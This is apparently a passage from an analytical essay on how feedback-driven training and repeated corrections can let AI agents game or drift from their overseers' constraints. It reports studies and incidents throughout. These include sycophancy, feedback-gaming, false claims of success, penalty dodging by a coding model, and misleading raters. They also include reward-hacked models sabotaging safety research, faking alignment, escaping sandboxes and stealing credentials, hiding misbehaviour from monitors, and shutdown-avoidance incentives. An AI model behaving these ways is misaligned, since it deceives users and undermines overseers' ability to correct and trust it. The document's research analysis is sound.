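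The other repair used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but in the therapy and political settings the chatbot still learned to behave badly from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter had trouble recognising. More generally, training a system against a monitor can teach it to hide misbehaviour rather than stop it.

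The results don't show that filters are useless, since none of the four versions tested made things worse in every respect. But users can easily discover a false claim of a booking when they get to the airport, while a user who decides not to travel will probably never find out that the tool was broken.

### Hearts from real users

Williams and colleagues did not run their experiment on real people, which would have been expensive and ethically awkward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest later evidence, a commercial trial at Meta. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a message, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. They then trained three chatbots using this prediction and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, changing only the relative weight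 of the prediction. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts from the public.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, which helps explain the last column. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data, and the chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye to people who had not finished. In one conversation, it repeatedly wished a user a fantastic rest of the day while the user typed gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

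Han and colleagues saw obvious gaming only at the weight of 0.3. But in their own figures, more than half of the rise in goodbyes had already happened at 0.1, which suggests that the gaming differed only in degree. The lower weight avoided the absurd repetition that makes the problem easy to spot.

The reward model could predict users' reactions. Across ten earlier chatbots, none of them trained for hearts, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. Hearts went up after training, so the chatbot had got better at producing the reaction that Meta was measuring. Some of that increase may be a real improvement, since the answers also became more cheerful and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The fall in helpfulness is harder to excuse, but that measurement came from a separate reward model trained on the judgements of expert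 annotators, who may value different things from the people who gave the hearts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a more troubling example of the same behavior to the public in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

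The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published no comparison with and without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

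The checks before launch missed the model's sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just begun to use as a reward, so a model that had learned to collect approval would do well in them.

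The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and users' reactions that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

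Most sycophancy may not come from people's liking for agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. After learning from example answers, but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest increases came after preference training, when OLMo 3 went from 81.8% to 93.5% on a test of agreement with users' opinions during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

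These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference training used fixed collections of comparisons. A reward based on live public ratings gives a model many more chances to learn what pleases people, so the result does not rule out the thumbs-up data as a cause in OpenAI's case. But it does mean a developer who removes human ratings from training should still expect some sycophancy.

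### A coding agent that dodged its penalties

Composer, Cursor's coding model, is the product most like the agents in earlier sections. Jackson and colleagues report two ways in which it learned to avoid negative feedback from its users. Both are real examples of the incentive calculated in the previous section.

Cursor's model Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which the call was invalid, so an invalid call could never count against the model. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

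Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, a habit that was harder to recognise than the first because it looked polite. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to people's code, and it could not be penalised for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask some questions, since requests can be ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. An office manager might be slower to notice the same habit in a purchasing agent, and might even welcome the questions.

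Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes gaming more likely but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas users trying to get work done will complain. The argument has some merit, but it applies only to failures that users can see, and Cursor found the excess of questions through its statistics rather than user complaints. Composer's training also brought measurable gains. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

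### Paid raters and a disputed result

These systems all learned from real or simulated users, but most RLHF has relied on paid annotators. The best-known evidence that RLHF can teach a model to mislead annotators comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write code that solved a problem.

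The reading task used two reward models in separate runs. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other had learned from general comparisons of chatbots. For programming, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The model's training made them more likely to approve its work, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely improved the work's accuracy. Their *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose sharply.

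| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Carelessness by the raters does not explain the increase, since they used the full three minutes on answers from both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and even wrong ones could pass every test the raters wrote. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

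Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading task had been nearly impossible. The code cut every story to 482 tokens, or word fragments, though the average story has about 5,000. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, judged that in about 86 to 88% of cases the text left was not enough to answer the question. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could not recognise a right answer, and there was little to reward except persuasive writing. When they repeated the original training, the resulting model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

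Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training, giving both models access to the whole story. This required a newer language model that could read longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

To test how much the missing text mattered, the researchers cut the stories again but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story accounts for most of the gain. But even with the stories cut, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Their test therefore doesn't fully support their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the gaming. A model whose accuracy stays near chance could also still be growing more persuasive, which only a study with human raters would show.

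They did not run one. They also reran only one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. The usually quoted figure from Wen and colleagues, a rise of 24.1 percentage points, comes from the other reading set-up. That set-up had the same flaw, and nobody has rerun it with the stories restored. The 18.3-point rise in programming is less doubtful, though the software cut off roughly a third of those problem descriptions too.

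The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because information is also limited when humans evaluate models in practice. The original paper does not mention this choice. The explanation is somewhat convincing for the judges, since a 5,000-token story takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read, and raters with three minutes could not have read it properly either. It is much less convincing for the model being trained, since a developer would be unlikely to train a model on questions it cannot answer.

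Training will still reward whatever sounds right if a system often cannot do the task and its judge cannot tell. An office manager who sees only "pay invoice 4471" is in a similar position to a reward model that scores answers about a story without seeing it.

Chandna and colleagues doubt only that this experiment shows much about ordinary RLHF with paid annotators. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead (Carroll, one of the group, also worked on the simulated bookings), and that misleading behavior has already appeared in products trained on *user* feedback.

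### When gaming one reward changes other behaviour

In the examples so far, the harm was largely confined to the behavior being scored. Separate experiments test whether a model that learns to cheat in one setting will misbehave in others. They study *reward hacking*, which means exploiting any flaw in a reward, whether or not the reward comes from a person. In most of these experiments, it comes from automatic tests of code.

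In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests. The misbehaviour included sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims (recounted in Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*).

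Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with openly available models. They got the models to cheat fairly easily, but the wider misbehaviour appeared inconsistently. The highest average rate of misbehaviour they report across all their tests was about 15%. Much of that came from a single scenario in which a model could frame a colleague for misconduct, which one trained model did 71% of the time. The largest model they tried, GPT-OSS-120B, barely changed in one set-up and became better behaved in another. An earlier paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), also found little misalignment in two OpenAI models that had learned to cheat. Both scored 0% on its main test, although an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" had become more active in one of them.

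In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned on evaluations unrelated to coding. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it cheated just as much, but its other behaviour stayed about as good as that of models that had never cheated.

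This suggests that the wider damage depends on both the cheating and how the model interprets it. If so, an agent rewarded for splitting payments against the rules might learn something worse than one that splits them with permission. But the effect is not reliable. Jose and Stastny note that the British group found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

The researchers also tried to instill the same idea beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described cheating favorably, even under hostile questioning. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models trained without these documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Asking a model whether it accepts a principle is therefore a poor way to predict how it will respond to later training.

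Scale may matter a great deal. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained an Opus-sized model on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model then broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

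The same model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader to satisfy. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was protecting itself or pursuing rewards beyond the task, and they say ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed a problem. They chose environments they knew to be faulty, so a normal training run should contain far fewer opportunities to cheat. But Anthropic has admitted, in its assessment of real security incidents in 2026, that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment that severe. It adds that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

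An agent like this would be hard to correct. Its overseers would mostly see it when someone was judging the result, and their corrections could teach it more about what satisfies the judge.

### What separates the cases

The cases differ most clearly in what the judge could see. In the experiment by Chandna and colleagues, restoring the stories raised accuracy from near chance to 72%, with their other changes held fixed. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers instead of predicted approval, it became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often. Simulated travellers rewarded false bookings because they never saw the error message. Better information would have done little for the political conversations, though, because those users could read every word and liked being agreed with.

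Who gives the feedback also matters. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, which is how the chatbot could single out 2% of them. They also have a stake in the answer and may prefer a pleasant one. The overseer of a working agent is much more like a user than an annotator. The office manager wants the paper to arrive, and the purchasing agent may have a year's record of what that manager lets through.

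Another factor is how strongly training pushes the system to raise its score. Meta's trial is the best evidence of this, because its three chatbots differed only in the weight given to hearts, and the hearts came from real people. Williams and colleagues applied much stronger pressure in their simulated experiments, training until the ratings stopped rising and then evaluating the version that had earned the highest ones. In OpenAI's case, sycophancy increased when the reward that had restrained it lost influence.

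No weight in these studies is known to be safe, and goodbyes nearly tripled even at the lower of Meta's two weights. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, but they have not yet tried this. A purchasing agent trained only on the manager's approvals and denials would have no second score, so the firm would have to build one, perhaps from later audits of the agent's purchases.

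## How repeated corrections can change what a constraint means

An agent and its overseers can end up with a constraint that nobody chose, even when the agent isn't gaming anything and the overseers judge every request honestly. Suppose the office manager tolerates small overruns, approving first payments to new suppliers up to 10% over the limit and denying larger ones. After each round, the purchasing agent's software sets the new limit to the highest amount the manager routinely approved.

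| After round | Limit | Above the previous limit | Above the original 500 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 euros | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 605 euros | 10% | 21% |
| 4 | 732 euros | 10% | 46% |
| 6 | 886 euros | 10% | 77% |
| 8 | 1,072 euros | 10% | 114% |

After *n* rounds the limit is $500 \times 1.1^n$ euros. It eventually doubles, although the manager never decided to double it and only judged, each time, that a 10% difference was not worth an argument. If a stricter manager tolerates only 2%, the limit still doubles after about 35 rounds. This can happen without the agent pushing for a higher limit, because prices vary and some orders will always come in slightly over the current one.

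The limit keeps rising only if the manager's idea of "slightly over" rises with it. A manager who compared every request with the original 500 euros would refuse to pay 605 in the second round, and the limit would stay at 550. A manager who felt sure that 800 euros was too much for a first order would stop the rise there.

This update rule is deliberately crude, and a careful developer would probably spot the problem. But designs that automate a decision once people have approved it often enough could cause the same problem in a way that is harder to notice.

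### Evidence from one side of the limit

The limit also rises because of missing data. The agent makes payments below the limit without asking, so the manager only sees requests above it. An approval suggests that the limit could be higher and a denial leaves it where it is, so no response suggests lowering it. After the first round, the manager no longer sees payments between 500 and 550 euros. If fraudsters start sending invoices for 540 euros, the manager's corrections won't reflect them.

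When an agent always stays within a strictly enforced limit, its behavior provides no evidence about what would happen past the limit. If the software blocks every payment over 500 euros and the agent learns not to propose them, nobody finds out whether payments of 600 euros would have been fine. A year without fraud also wouldn't show whether the limit prevented fraud or was never needed.

Approvals just over the limit produce evidence, but it can be misleading when losses are rare. If 1% of such payments are fraudulent, the manager has a 60% chance of approving 50 in a row without a loss.

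*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learned from this kind of one-sided feedback. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with simulated email, calendars, and health and financial records. During the first five tasks of each sequence, a language model told the agent whether it had completed each task, but the agent never received feedback about safety. It could store lessons as instructions, memories or reusable tools. Five more tasks then tested the agent's safety with learning switched off.

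The learning agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for identical agents that had stored nothing. But they often turned a fix for one task into a rule for all future ones. Some took a demand for completeness or speed as permission to skip confirmation, and one wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, instead of by default. The learning agents failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, while the agents that had stored nothing failed none.

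That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for tests that the learning agent would fail and the other would pass. Across all the versions of the tests they tried, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the others failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, though the versions still came from a search for failures.

Stored lessons can change an agent more abruptly than the moving limit does. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that, in a simulated customer-service job, particular incidents in the agent's memory could trigger a sudden loss of safety.

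### Permissions that people widen themselves

In Claude Code, users can write allow-rules, which let commands of a given form run without a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer) by June 2026. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule for a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much because a Python program can start almost any other command.

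Anthropic's wording suggests that these are shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of that growth may come from rules accumulating, since a user who writes one during a busy week is counted until somebody deletes the rule.

People evidently widen what agents may do, and quickly. But the figures don't show that any model learned a wider rule, since allow-rules leave the model unchanged. It is also unclear how many users understood what they were permitting. Someone who wrote an allow-rule for Python to avoid prompts about a test script may have been deciding only about test scripts.

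Claude Code's automatic mode ignores the broadest rules because they would let commands bypass the automated reviewer. It doesn't change the user's settings files, and the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### Standards that change during grading

The moving limit requires a manager whose standard shifts with what the agent does. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar shift among nine software practitioners as they graded a language model's work, which was to pick out named things, such as companies, from tweets. The practitioners wrote criteria for good answers and marked answers as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen then searched for automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

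Two practitioners required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, and at first they failed any answer that broke this rule. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns. Five of the nine participants reinterpreted their criteria in similar ways, and the same five wanted to add new criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of mistake. One participant said "it's hard to know until you see it". Shankar and colleagues use the term *criteria drift* for this process, in which people need criteria to grade answers but discover what their criteria are by grading.

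The practitioners may have moved from "all" to "most" because they realised their first rule was stricter than the job required, or because they had got used to the model's mistakes. Shankar and colleagues describe the changes as fitting the criteria to the model's behaviour, which sounds more like the second explanation, but the study had no independent measure of which standard was better. The participants also spent only a short time on a task the researchers had supplied. Their standards might have settled with more time, although Shankar and colleagues doubt it.

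Drifting standards cause trouble for a learner because a year of corrections may reflect several standards, while ordinary training treats them all as evidence of one. One participant twice marked an answer as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks, so those two labels reflected a standard the person no longer held.

Written criteria were also ambiguous. All the practitioners wanted answers without hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and suited only the second practitioner.

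### Open texture and the common law

Legal philosophers have long argued that nobody can complete a rule before applying it. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), called this the *open texture* of rules. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly keeps out cars, but its author may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. Hart gave two reasons for this. The first is our "relative ignorance of fact", which means that rule-makers can't foresee every case. The second is our "relative indeterminacy of aim", which means that until somebody arrives with a toy car, rule-makers haven't decided how much peace in the park they would give up for children's pleasure. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies both reasons to AI.

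The 500-euro rule is open in both ways. Whoever wrote it didn't foresee a supplier changing its name, and probably never decided how much delay the firm would accept for a given amount of protection against fraud.

This gives defenders of learning from corrections their best reply to the charge that corrections erode a rule. If a rule is incomplete until people apply it, then applying it to new cases adds to its meaning instead of wearing it away. Common-law courts have worked like this for centuries. As Caputo describes it, a judge looks for the pattern in earlier decisions, extends it to the new case, and gives reasons that later judges can use. Where the earlier decisions support more than one answer, the judge weighs the competing interests. On this view, a firm that ends up with a limit of 1,072 euros may have found out, case by case, what limit it wanted. Prices may have risen, or the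 staff may have become better at checking suppliers.

This is a convincing account of rules, and it implies that not every change in a constraint is damage. But court decisions are a reasonable way to develop a rule because they have several features that a manager's clicks lack.

Judges state their reasons, and later judges use them to work out how widely a decision applies. In the same way, "Approved because paper has gone up by 8%" would justify a higher limit for paper but not for furniture. If an overseer approves 550 euros without giving a reason, the learner has to guess how widely the approval applies.

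Courts also have recognised authority to settle what a rule means. The office manager may be entitled to approve a payment of 550 euros but not to change the limit, which might be the finance director's decision. Software that infers new limits from approvals lets whoever answers the prompts make that decision instead, without informing either person.

Consistency is harder to judge, because each step of the moving limit was consistent with the one before. A court has to reconcile its decision with the whole line of earlier cases, and precedent sometimes requires judges to follow decisions they disagree with. By that standard, an automatic payment of 1,000 euros is clearly inconsistent with the original limit and with the first round of denials, which refused everything over 550 euros. But this kind of consistency conflicts with honest labelling. The practitioner who graded answers to match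 earlier marks was doing roughly what precedent requires of a judge, and the grades became worse evidence of what that person wanted.

Finally, people can reverse a legal development because they can see it. When the US Supreme Court overturned its own precedent on abortion in 2022, the dissenting judges wrote that the majority had abandoned the principle that courts follow earlier decisions. The firm can reverse a stored limit just as easily if somebody notices that it has changed. If the change is in the model's parameters, the firm may have to restore the whole earlier model to undo it.

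If the finance director raised the limit to 700 euros in a dated note that gave a reason and a way to reverse the change, the new limit would meet all four criteria. The 1,072-euro limit meets at most one, since it can be reversed if the firm has kept a record of it. It is therefore constraint drift, even if 1,072 euros is a sensible figure.

### The normalisation of deviance

People can follow proper procedure and still gradually weaken a constraint. The best-known example is NASA, which lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces both losses to what she calls the *normalisation of deviance*, in which technical experts came to treat departures from expected performance as normal.

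Challenger's O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of its booster rockets, failed. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for erosion. Sometimes the flight after an eroded seal had little or no damage, and engineers concluded that they had fixed or understood the problem. Erosion then became so frequent that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each safe return strengthened the belief that it was safe to fly. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA also waived the O-ring requirements, in effect accepting a small amount of erosion.

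The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger was lost. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. If every launch had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38%.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan found NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and followed it consistently, although she had expected to find managers breaking rules. Before each launch, a formal four-level review examined the risks and was open to objections. The people with the authority to decide gave their reasons, and they could have grounded the shuttle, as they did for other faults.

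So the features that separate a legitimate change from one nobody decided on don't guarantee a good result. Vaughan attributes the failure of the reviews mostly to problems with information. Senior officials depended on the project's own engineers for evidence, and each assessment became the basis for the next. NASA's internal safety staff had lost people and funding, and could not run their own tests to challenge the project's claims. The official investigation also found that the system for tracking faults had kept no record of waivers. An office manager who knows only what the purchasing agent puts in its requests depends on the agent in much the same way.

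The comparison between NASA's engineers and AI agents is an analogy, since the engineers were people judging hardware and no learning algorithm was involved. The analogy is popular among software developers. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommends an essay in which Johann Rehberger applies the idea to AI, and summarises it as a story about organisations that ignore safety protocols and get away with it. That version is more comforting than Vaughan's because it treats the trouble as disobedience, which stricter obedience would have cured.

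### When the agent does not act on the rule

In all these cases, people's approvals changed the constraint. An agent's behavior can also diverge from a rule whose wording has not changed. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rule taught to an agent actually guided its choices.

*Governed Individuation*, a companion report also by Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), describes the design. An agent chose which capability to use for a task, and software refused certain choices. A language model then read the record of refusals and wrote a general principle to explain them. The researchers gave the agent this principle and tested the agent on new tasks, where the forbidden options had names it had never seen. For comparison, they also tested the agent with no principle and with one drawn from shuffled records, which paired the same refused actions with the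 wrong reasons.

| Model | Forbidden choices proposed with no principle | With the learned principle |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34% | 0% |
| Qwen | 43% | 26% |
| Phi | 55% | 43% |

The shuffled version improved results as much as the learned principle did on Mistral, and more on the other two models, so the agents had apparently become more wary in general without grasping the specific rule. On Mistral, where the learned principle worked best, it also led the agent to refuse more permitted actions than any alternative did. Each model was tested on only seven new tasks, too few for any difference in the table to be statistically significant when the researchers counted by task.

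These are small models. On two much stronger ones, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qin and colleagues found the taught rule "causally inert", meaning that both models made the same reasonable choices with or without it. The researchers conclude that the models' behavior came from their own tendencies, which an operator did not write and cannot inspect.

This conclusion goes further than the test supports. A rule can't show any effect if the model would behave the same way without it, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the rule conflicted with the model's usual behavior. The two did conflict in Lim and Neo's experiment, where one written sentence stopped two coding agents from getting round file protections that they bypassed in most sessions without it. Qin and colleagues' test also used only 14 scenarios, and they have a stake in the answer because they propose enforcing limits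 outside the model.

Still, a rule that makes no difference today could matter later. Suppose the purchasing agent checks new suppliers' bank details because its model tends to be careful, and a stored rule also requires the checks. If the firm switches to a less careful model that gives the rule little weight, the checks could stop even though the rule hasn't changed. The overseers would have had no warning, because the agent had always done what the rule required.

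### Constraints that weaken during other training

Developers can also weaken a constraint by training a model on something unrelated to it. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that further training on harmless examples made models more willing to help with harmful requests. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reports that refusals dropped sharply within five training steps. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss as a form of forgetting, in which a network overwrites what it learned before as it learns new material.

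An agent that learns from corrections goes through many such updates. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured the effects of three in a row. They trained two models on code, summaries of German news and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. They then counted how often each model complied with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones that sounded alarming.

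| Model | Harmful requests: complied before | After three rounds | Harmless requests: refused before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 72.4% | 12.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 13.0% | 4.0% |

None of the training material was harmful, yet both models ended up more compliant with harmful requests in every order. Compliance didn't always rise steadily. In one order, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% in the last round, but it stayed above its starting level. The order also made a large difference. Llama's rate was 10.4% when science questions came first and averaged 47.7% when they came last. A developer who tested one update in isolation could therefore badly misjudge its effect in a sequence.

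Most people using these models would have noticed an improvement, because the models became better at the new tasks and refused harmless requests far less often. *SPQR* (2025) found the same pattern in image-generating models, and calls the loss of safety "silent" because image quality held steady or rose. A firm that trained its purchasing agent to handle furniture as well as stationery might see better orders and fewer needless questions, and not realise that the agent had also become less careful about new suppliers.

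These experiments used small language models trained on ordinary task data, not human corrections. The results therefore show that a constraint can weaken as a side effect of other learning, but not how fast this happens in an agent that people correct every day. Corrections that involve the constraint might even help maintain it.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado prevented the loss by mixing 500 safety examples into each round's 5,000 task examples, but the results depended heavily on which responses the model was trained to give. When they trained Mistral to give the safe answers supplied with the examples, it complied with only 1.0% of harmful requests but refused 66.4% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. When they trained it to reproduce the original model's predictions on the same examples, it complied with 46.7% of the harmful requests and refused 18.1% of the harmless ones. The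 second method kept the model much closer to the original, so it also preserved most of the original's tendency to comply with harmful requests.

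## Whether errors shrink or grow from one round to the next

The purchasing agent's moving limit kept rising because each round started from the result of the last. The excess over the original 500 euros was 50 euros after one round and 105 after two, and every later figure follows the same rule: multiply the previous excess by 1.1 and add 50. A general version of that rule covers any error that passes from round to round:

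$$e_{t+1} = k\,e_t + b$$

A simple model of the error is $e_{t+1} = k e_t + b$, where $e_t$ is how far the agent's behaviour departs from what its overseers intend after round $t$, $k$ is how much of that error carries into the next round, and $b$ is the new error each round adds. If $k$ is below 1, the error approaches $b/(1-k)$. With $b = 0.1$, it settles at 0.2 when $k$ is 0.5 and at 1.0 when $k$ is 0.9. If $k$ is 1 or more, the error grows without limit.

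Suppose the firm measures the error in thousands of euros that the agent misspends each month, and the error starts at 0.5.

| $k$ | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 2.89 | No limit |

The error can grow even when $k$ is below 1. At $k = 0.9$, it doubles before it levels off. The rows are also hard to tell apart early on, because after one round the difference between an error that will level off and one that never will is only 50 euros a month.

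Overseers lower $k$ when they find an old error and their correction removes it. A manager who compares every request with the original 500 euros brings $k$ down to zero, and the limit stops rising at 550 euros. $k$ rises when an error makes itself harder to detect, as when the agent writes the requests that the manager judges. It also rises when software treats past mistakes as precedents. New error comes from mistaken approvals, misread denials and training on unrelated tasks.

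Nobody has measured $k$ for a deployed agent. Measuring it would require an independent record, kept over many rounds, of what the overseers intended. Even then, a single value might be misleading, because people discover some kinds of error much sooner than others.

### Why a correctable agent might improve

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, argued in 2017 that an agent would tend to become better aligned over time if it chose each action according to what its overseer currently prefers. Overseers prefer, among other things, to know what the agent is doing, to hear about its mistakes and to be able to switch it off. The agent would therefore stop when told to, because the overseer wants it to stop.

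An agent's model of its overseer's preferences will be wrong in places. But Christiano pointed out that even an agent with a rough model can tell that the overseer would want it improved. The agent would help find its own remaining faults, and if it built a successor, it would try to give that successor the overseer's preferences instead of its own mistaken ones. An agent also doesn't need a precise model of people to predict that they object to being lied to, and more capable agents should predict this more reliably. Developers would then only have to build an agent close enough to what they intend that it falls within what Christiano called "a broad basin of attraction".

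The formula can describe a basin if $k$ depends on the size of the error. Let $k = 0.5 + 0.5e$, so that a badly mistaken agent gives its overseers less help. With $b = 0.1$, any error that starts below about 0.72 settles at about 0.28, and any error that starts higher grows without limit. If $b$ rises to 0.13, the basin disappears and the error grows wherever it starts. These numbers are invented, but they show that willingness to be corrected is not enough to keep errors small if each round brings too many new mistakes.

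Christiano's argument was informal and mostly covered situations like those in training. He acknowledged that some small changes could push an agent out of the basin. He also excluded agents that accept correction only because they share the overseer's long-term aims. A slight difference in aims could turn such an agent into an adversary.

### Why an agent might stop deferring

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) start from a different kind of agent, which they call *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. It must let people alter it or switch it off, must not deceive them, should repair or report broken safety measures, and must ensure that any agents it creates are corrigible too.

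An agent that maximises a fixed measure of success, $U$, has a reason not to do any of this. It judges every plan by $U$, including a plan to replace $U$. That plan usually scores badly, because an agent with another goal would usually achieve less of $U$. This is true even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it the other goal.

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose finishing its work is worth 10 to the agent, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the off button first. The agent can cut this chance to 10% by hiding a fault, or raise it to 90% by causing alarm. Either trick lowers the value of the finished work by 1.

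| Reward for shutting down | Do neither | Hide the fault | Cause alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent does best by leaving the shutdown button alone only when shutting down is worth as much to it as carrying on. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent has an incentive to prevent a shutdown, and if it is too high, an incentive to provoke one. An agent with balanced rewards is indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to repair a broken one or report a fault. It would therefore not give overseers the help that Christiano's argument relies on.

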